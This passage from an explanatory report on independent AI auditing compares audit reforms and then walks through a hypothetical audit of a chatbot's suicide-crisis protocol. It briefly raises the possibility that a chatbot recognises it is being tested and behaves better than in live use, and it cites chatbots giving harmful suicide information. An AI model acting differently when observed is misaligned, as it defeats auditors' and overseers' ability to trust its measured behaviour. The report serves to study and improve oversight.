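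Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain that the pollution board saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, so the dirtiest had the most to fear from an honest report.

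The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't establish how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher pay without doing more work if nobody re-checked them. Re-checks would be a weak incentive if factories could still reward a reputation for leniency. And an assigned auditor can't do a proper job for a fee that doesn't cover the measurements.

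Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and two differences matter for AI. First, some findings would be much harder to re-check. A second team could re-check a chatbot's helpline rate by sending new messages to the same version, much as the engineers re-checked a chimney, but a judgement that a developer's safety managers have real authority would be much harder to re-check. Second, the pollution board had power over the factories, and had cut off the electricity or water of about one in ten in the year before the experiment. More honest audits might change AI developers' behaviour less if the penalties are small compared with their revenue.

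### Accreditation and inspection

Desai wants minimum qualifications for AI assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Congress is considering a similar measure, the FRONTIER Act, which an essay in Fortune (2026) supports because it would create licensed "independent verification organizations". Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five such organizations, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Certification by one of these organizations would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability.

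Accreditation can keep out firms that plainly lack the skills, but it may also exclude small specialist groups that can't afford the paperwork, even if they understand the models better than larger firms do. The main weakness of accreditation is that an accreditor needs a standard to assess auditors against, and frontier AI audits don't have one. A licence also doesn't change who pays the auditor. Many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were certified.

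A stronger version would include inspections of the auditors' work. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and fines them. Its inspectors also examine the files from selected finished audits. In 2023 they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so this overstates the failure rate for all audits, but it shows that licensed professionals can still do a lot of poor work.

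The accounting board had a budget of about $400 million for 2025. A body for AI could be far smaller, but it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the auditors and the developers. Inspectors also review files after the audit, when a faulty chatbot may have been in use for months. Having them repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests, as in the Gujarat re-checks, would probably be more useful. According to Stan, Jay Clayton chairs the White House task force on the accord. He used to head the agency that supervises the accounting board. The White House's published deadlines include no such body for AI.

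### Taking the money out of the company's hands

In a pooled fund, developers pay a levy and someone else pays the auditors. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. An article in Tech Policy Press also proposes a funding plan, because many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

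A flat levy would fall most heavily on smaller developers. A $3 million levy would be 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but hardly noticeable for the largest companies. A levy based on revenue would avoid this, but the largest companies would then provide most of the money and might expect a say in how the fund works. A fund is also of limited use if each company still picks its auditor, because the auditor then has a reason to please the company. Random assignment would remove that incentive, but it is difficult when few auditors are qualified and some have conflicts of interest with particular developers.

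LawAI proposes mandatory insurance instead, so that an insurer liable for accidents has a reason to check the developer carefully. Every covered developer would then have to pay premiums, and there have been too few catastrophes to calculate a fair premium. The insurer's incentive is also weakest for the worst accidents, because an insurer with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than that, whether the accident causes $3 billion or $300 billion in damage.

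### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period keeps people or firms from moving too quickly between working for a company and auditing it. The Digital Services Act's 12-month rule covers firms that sell other services related to the audit. A similar rule for individuals could stop an evaluator from taking a job at a developer for a year after assessing it. A member of METR's team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, which suggests that such moves are a realistic concern.

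A two-year ban on moving between a developer and its auditor is easy to write, but the people who know most about how a developer tests its models often worked there recently, and the ban would keep them out when their knowledge is most useful. It also wouldn't change who pays the auditor, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company in the third year may still go easy on it.

### Evaluators inside the company

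In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators have editorial control, disclose conflicts and have no other significant business with the company. It doesn't own or govern them, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
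2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and they may publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only certain interests, such as security and intellectual property.
4. Companies can't retaliate over unwelcome findings, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
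5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The letter's ban on other significant business goes further and could be a problem for Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 that included training about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

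Embedding auditors in a company takes up staff time and creates security risks, because secrets can leak through any outsider who has an employee's access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The letter's conditions are voluntary, and a company can end the arrangement. The conditions could also lead to disputes about redaction, because a company could argue that the exception for intellectual property covers redactions like those in METR's November report, although under the letter those redactions would eventually expire. Evaluators who share an office with the safety team for a year may also start to see problems the way the team does. Involving several organisations should reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it.

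### Who is competent?

AI auditors have little experience to draw on, particularly in auditing how the parts of a system work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about such "system integration audits". Of these, 65.5% proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Aviation requires independent outside auditors for these audits, but Davis and colleagues found that auditor roles in the AI literature departed from traditional expectations of independence. Their searches ended in November 2024 and could not cover confidential commercial audits, so the review is a better guide to published research than to current practice. They also cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. An expert in testing models may therefore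 have little practice in spotting problems with how components are combined, such as a translation tool placed after the safety filter.

The accounting and certification firms emphasise their experience with evidence, internal controls and conflicts of interest. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, accepts that technical evaluators know more about how models behave, and argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. That seems right, though her proposals would increase demand for her firm's services.

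Technical evaluators put more weight on knowing how AI tests go wrong. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for deep technical expertise in each risk area. Its signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the heads of the evaluation groups Transluce and FAR.AI and a co-founder of AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents. Their organisations could gain access, influence or business from the letter's conditions. METR doesn't take payment from Anthropic for its reviews, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. It is therefore less exposed to losing a client than a commercial firm, but it depends on its donors and on companies continuing to give it access.

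Civil-society groups worry more about which harms get attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Two of the Center's staff also co-wrote *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper with the Ada Lovelace Institute on how AI assurance might become a profession. Advocacy groups have an interest in rules that give them a voice, and technology companies have been among the Center's donors. Still, someone who works with teenagers would probably think to test whether a chatbot understands how teenagers talk about self-harm, while a frontier model specialist might not.

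The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers outside assessment valuable but says that few organisations can do it rigorously and securely. Its members would benefit if lawmakers delayed mandatory audits for this reason, but people with no such interest also report a shortage of qualified auditors.

The skills an auditor needs depend on the claim being audited. An accounting firm could probably check whether a developer followed its own release procedure, with a few specialists to explain the records. For the helpline claim, the team would also need a statistician, an engineer who can read filter logs and a clinician who can judge the replies. SB 315 lets an auditor contract with outside experts, so one firm doesn't have to employ them all. The lead auditor would also have to check each contractor for conflicts of interest, since the engineer who understands the filter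 best may have helped to build it.

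## How would an audit of one chatbot claim run from start to finish?

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to adults in California and publishes this claim: "When a user discloses suicidal intent, our chatbot follows our published crisis protocol in at least 98% of conversations." An auditor runs 1,500 test conversations and finds 12 failures, well below the 2% the claim allows. But 9 of the 12 are among the 200 long conversations, and the auditor gives an adverse opinion. The company, the auditor and their results are invented, but the laws and studies are real.

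### What California's law requires

The company has its protocol because of California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

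A company may offer such a chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The company must publish the protocol's details on its website.

From 1 July 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of referrals in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals is hard to interpret alone, because 9,800 referrals could be 98% of 10,000 disclosures or 49% of 20,000. An earlier draft would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Readers could then have compared referrals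 with detections, but not with undetected disclosures.

SB 243 sets no success rate, so the 98% is the company's own figure. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it is unclear whether one missed referral counts as a violation if the protocol usually works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that what counts as a sufficient protocol is "wide ranging and vague", as quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025).

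SB 243 doesn't require an audit either. In July 2025, the bill still required regular third-party audits and a published summary of the findings, according to a California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers removed the audits in amendments of 4 September 2025 and relied on self-reporting instead. Three days later, the campaign group Tech Oversight withdrew its support, warning in its letter, *SB 243* (2025), that the weakened bill could give parents and users "a false sense of protection".

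A year later, California brought audits back for chatbots that children may use. SB 1119 (Adam's Law) requires an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's release if that is later, and then every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the auditor must report whether the company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and describe how the company tested its safeguards. The auditor doesn't have to report how often the safeguards fail, and the public gets only a high-level summary.

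The bill contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027. That law, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The company in the example excludes children, so neither law requires it to hire an auditor. It hires one because a health insurer wants independent evidence before recommending the chatbot to its members.

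### Scope and criteria

The audit covers the phone app, used in English by adults in California, from 1 July to 30 September 2026. The report lists the model version, system prompt, filter settings and routing rules in use during that period. The audit excludes Spanish, a serious gap in California that the insurer should know about before relying on the result.

The auditor then has to decide what counts as disclosing suicidal intent. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology separated acute warning signs, which call for immediate help, from broader signs such as hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) lists the acute signs as threatening suicide, looking for ways to do it, and talking or writing about death. The auditor and the company agree to count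 the acute signs as disclosures, and they write examples for the graders, who might otherwise count a user drafting a eulogy for a grandparent.

This definition is narrower than the trigger in SB 243, which includes self-harm without suicidal intent. The auditor therefore can't give an opinion on whether the company complies with the whole law.

The company's published protocol has four rules for the chatbot's reply:

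1. It gives the number of 988, the American crisis line, and a way to contact a crisis service by text.
2. It tells a user in immediate danger to call emergency services.
3. It contains no information about methods of suicide.
4. It deals with the disclosure before returning to whatever the user was asking about.

A conversation fails if the chatbot breaks any of these rules. The rules were chosen to be easy to check, because even experts often disagree about what makes a reply good. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and showed little agreement, partly because some prioritized safety and others prioritized keeping the person engaged.

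Before testing, the auditor also sets the pass rule. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate must be at most 2%, both for all disclosures and for those in long conversations.

The audit report can state what a 2% failure rate would mean in practice. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same were true of a chatbot with a million weekly users, about 1,500 people would have such conversations each week, and the chatbot could mishandle about 30 of them and still meet the 98% claim. The insurer may find this unacceptable, but the auditor's job is to check the company's claim.

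### The claim tree

The company's assurance case divides the claim into four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | What it has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chatbot recognises disclosures | At least 99% recognised | Test conversations with clinicians' labels |
| 2. Once it recognises a disclosure, it follows the protocol | All four rules followed at least 99% of the time | Graded replies from the same tests |
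| 3. It also does both in long conversations | At least 98% for the two steps together | A separate sample of long conversations |
| 4. The tested configuration is the deployed one | No unexplained difference | Logs, settings and change records |

The first two need 99% because the chatbot has to get both steps right. If each worked 98% of the time, the whole protocol would work only about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98). If each works 99% of the time, the protocol works just over 98% of the time.

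The company's argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the test conversations resemble real disclosures in every way that affects the failure rate.

### Planning the tests

Long conversations get their own sub-claim because chatbots can respond quite differently when distress emerges slowly. Peart and colleagues tested six models with a scripted conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend. The user also mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the 21st message or spread over the conversation. Mental health support workers had decided how strongly a chatbot should respond. GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came in one message but only 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 met it in 97% and 87%, respectively.

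The study is a good reason for the audit to include users who reveal their intent gradually, but its results don't predict the failure rate of the company's chatbot. The researchers chose signs that fell short of a crisis, and they tested the models without the system prompts and filters a product would have.

The auditor can produce the user's side of the conversation with a fixed script or a language model. A fixed script sends every version of the chatbot the same messages, but it can't answer when the chatbot asks how the user is. A language model playing the user can answer, though the conversation may run out of material. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes pilot tests of 10 to 30 turns in which most simulated conversations had converged by around turn 15. Users also differ in how they react to a refusal or a suggestion to seek help, which *SAFE-Teen*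 (2026) tests by holding the scenario fixed and varying the simulated teenager's behaviour.

The auditor settles on 1,300 short conversations of up to 20 user messages and 200 longer ones. Each has its own scenario. A language model plays the user, but clinicians write the main turning points of the long conversations so that they don't become repetitive.

All the tests run through ordinary accounts in the phone app, so they include features such as routing. OpenAI, for example, moves some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The auditor compares the model version, filter settings and routing in the test logs with those in a sample of live logs from the same days and finds no difference, which supports sub-claim 4.

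### Why not just use real conversations?

Disclosures of suicidal thoughts or self-harm are too rare in random samples to test a chatbot's response to them well. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. In one part of the study, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found 6 with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot gave crisis resources in all 6.

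From this, the researchers calculate that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain a disclosure that the chatbot mishandles. That is a useful figure for Ash as a whole, but the 98% claim is about disclosures, and the random sample had only 6 of those. With 6 successes and no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate per disclosure is about 39%:

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

The larger part of the study found more disclosures, but it relied on automated searches. Simulated conversations therefore remain the main evidence, and the auditor uses the company's records to check whether the simulations are realistic.

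### Twelve failures

The auditor's graders find these failures, and people confirm each one:

| Conversations | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | 95% bound (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,300 | 3 | 0.2% | At most 0.6% |
| Long | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | At least 2.4% |
| All | 1,500 | 12 | 0.8% | At most 1.3% |

Taken together, the tests pass easily, and so do sub-claims 1 and 2. The chatbot missed 7 of 1,500 disclosures (0.5%, with an upper bound of 0.9%) and broke a rule in 5 of the 1,493 it recognised (0.3%, with an upper bound of 0.7%).

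Sub-claim 3 fails because, with 9 failures in a sample of 200, even the lower bound on the failure rate is above 2%. The sample was rather small, and even one failure would have left the upper bound above 2%, but the company can't attribute this result to the sample size.

In 6 of the 9 long failures, the chatbot didn't recognise the disclosure at all. The auditor reads the transcripts and notices that users had mentioned a plan early on and later referred back to it vaguely, with phrases such as "I think tonight is the night". The company's filter missed the connection because it scored each message separately.

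### Looking for defeaters

The auditor now looks for reasons to doubt the results. One is that the chatbot might have recognised the tests and behaved unusually well. The auditor checks how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested and finds that such mentions are about equally rare in the tests and in live use, which reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it.

Another doubt is whether the chatbot's memory of earlier chats would change the results, since the test accounts were new and many users have months of history. The auditor repeats 100 of the tests on accounts with three months of ordinary conversations, and the outcomes match.

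The third doubt is about the mix of cases, and the company can't answer it. Long conversations made up 200 of the 1,500 tests, or about 13%. The 0.8% failure rate is therefore a fair estimate for real users only if about 13% of real disclosures come in long conversations. If the share is L, the expected failure rate is:

failure rate = L × 4.5% + (1 − L) × 0.23%

| Share of real disclosures in long conversations | Expected failure rate | Upper 95% bound (approximate) |
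|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 75% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

If half of real disclosures come in long conversations, the expected failure rate is about 2.4%, and the main claim fails too. The expected rate exceeds 2% once long conversations account for more than about 41% of disclosures. Under the auditor's stricter rule, which allows for sampling error, the claim holds only up to a share of about 23%.

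The company replies that 13% of its conversations are long, so the tests used the right mix. But that figure covers all conversations, including those about recipes and homework. People may talk for a long time before they mention suicide, so the share of long conversations could be much higher among those in which they do.

The company's crisis filter records where in a conversation it detects a disclosure. The auditor asks for these records, and clinicians remove the false alarms from a random sample. About half of the remaining disclosures are in long conversations. The true share is probably a little higher, because the filter misses disclosures more often in long conversations. The auditor also can't use the records to count failures directly, because they omit the disclosures the filter missed.

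A mix that is too hard would mislead in the other direction. OpenAI has described some of its safety tests as close to a "worst case", with very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. If the auditor had used only such conversations, a 4.5% failure rate would not have refuted the 98% claim. Whoever makes the argument has to defend the mix, most simply by measuring it and weighting the results accordingly.

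### A model opinion

The auditor could consider a qualified opinion, in which the claim holds "except for" long conversations. That might be reasonable if such conversations were rare. Here the exception would cover about half of all disclosures, so the auditor gives an adverse opinion:

> To Company X and Insurer Y: We examined Company X's claim that its chatbot follows the company's published crisis protocol in at least 98% of conversations in which a user discloses suicidal intent. Our work covered adults using the phone app in English in California from 1 July to 30 September 2026. Company X is responsible for the claim. We planned our work to obtain reasonable assurance, using the criteria in Appendix A, which we fixed before testing. The chatbot broke the protocol in 12 of our 1,500 test conversations (0.8%), including 9 of the 200 long conversations (4.5%, with a lower 95% bound of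 2.4%). According to Company X's records, about half of real disclosures occur in long conversations. With that weighting, our best estimate of the failure rate is 2.4%, above the 2% that the claim allows. In our opinion, because of these failures, the chatbot did not meet the criteria, and the evidence does not support Company X's claim. We give no opinion on other languages, users under 18, compliance with SB 243 as a whole, or users' welfare. This opinion applies only to the configuration in Appendix B and ceases to apply if any event in Appendix C occurs.

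The auditor words the conclusion about the main claim carefully because the 2.4% estimate doesn't prove that the true rate exceeds 2%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 4%. But the company made the claim and has to support it. The auditor can be more definite about long conversations, since the whole plausible range for them is above the limit.

The report also recommends that the filter read the conversation as a whole. If the company makes that change, it needs a new test of long conversations, with new scenarios so that it can't pass by fixing only the nine that failed. At most one failure in a sample of 236 would meet the 2% limit for long conversations, though the auditor would also have to check that the new filter didn't perform worse on short ones.

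### Which events would void the opinion?

Appendix C lists changes that would make the results out of date, and discoveries that would mean the auditor should never have relied on them:

- The company changes the model, system prompt, crisis filter, memory or routing, unless a repeat of the tests shows that the failure rate has stayed the same.
- The company rewrites the protocol, or a crisis service changes its contact details.
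- The company opens the chatbot to a new group, such as teenagers.
- The share of disclosures in long conversations moves by more than ten percentage points.
- The auditor learns that the company treated the test accounts differently or withheld relevant records.
- Real conversations reveal a type of failure that the tests didn't include.

The first condition matters because small updates can change a chatbot's behavior a lot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for two versions of GPT-5, from 15 August and 3 October 2025. On the test of replies to users who express an intent to harm themselves, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933, so the share of bad replies fell by almost half in seven weeks. Updates can also make a chatbot's replies worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

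Adam's Law has a looser rule. A company must get a new audit before releasing a substantial modification only if its own risk assessment shows a greater risk to children. A company that wrongly thought its new filter was harmless could keep relying on the old audit for up to two years. An auditor can write stricter conditions into the report, but no one would notice when one is met unless the company sent the auditor its change records.

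An adverse opinion also expires. If the company replaces its filter in November, a newspaper that quotes the 4.5% figure in December should mention that it applies to the old filter.

### What the insurer would learn from a certificate alone

Suppose the company had run the same 1,500 tests itself and hired a certification body to assess it against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. The certification auditors would find a written test plan with a 98% threshold, results showing 99.2% compliance, and the signature of the manager who approved the release. They would also find an impact assessment and a procedure for correcting faults. The insurer would then receive a certificate with a sentence like this:

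> The AI management system of Company X, covering the development and operation of its chatbot, conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.

That sentence could be correct, but the insurer would learn nothing from it about the nine failures or the mix of cases.

A thorough certification auditor might ask why only 13% of the test conversations were long. If the company had no good answer, the auditor might record a minor nonconformity, which wouldn't necessarily block the certificate. The certificate still has some value for the insurer, because a company with a working procedure for correcting faults is more likely to fix the filter once somebody finds the problem.

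### Following the protocol and helping the user

A chatbot that followed the protocol every time might still not help its users. It could paste the same paragraph with the 988 number into every reply, and a user who felt dismissed might close the app and never call.

A conversation can also fail an audit even though it seems to have helped the user. In the audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues counted one conversation as a failure because the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but gave no crisis resources. The user left positive feedback saying that the urge had gone away. The researchers were right to count the failure, since one good outcome doesn't show that leaving out crisis resources is safe, but the case shows that measuring compliance is different from measuring benefit.

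In a poll for the charity Mental Health UK, cited by Peart and colleagues, 66% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These are self-reports, so the poll can't establish what the chatbots caused.

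The claim also leaves out everyone who never discloses. Peart and colleagues cite a British report on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. If trained staff often fail to see the danger, a chatbot that responds only to explicit statements will probably miss many people too, and this audit would not count those misses as failures. A chatbot that responded to weaker signs could help, but it would also interrupt people who had only slept badly, and some might learn to ignore the warnings.

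To find out whether the protocol helps, the company would have to study what happens to users afterwards. For example, it could randomly assign users to one of two versions of the reply that both follow the protocol, count how many in each group contact the crisis line, and ask those who agree to a follow-up how they are a week later.
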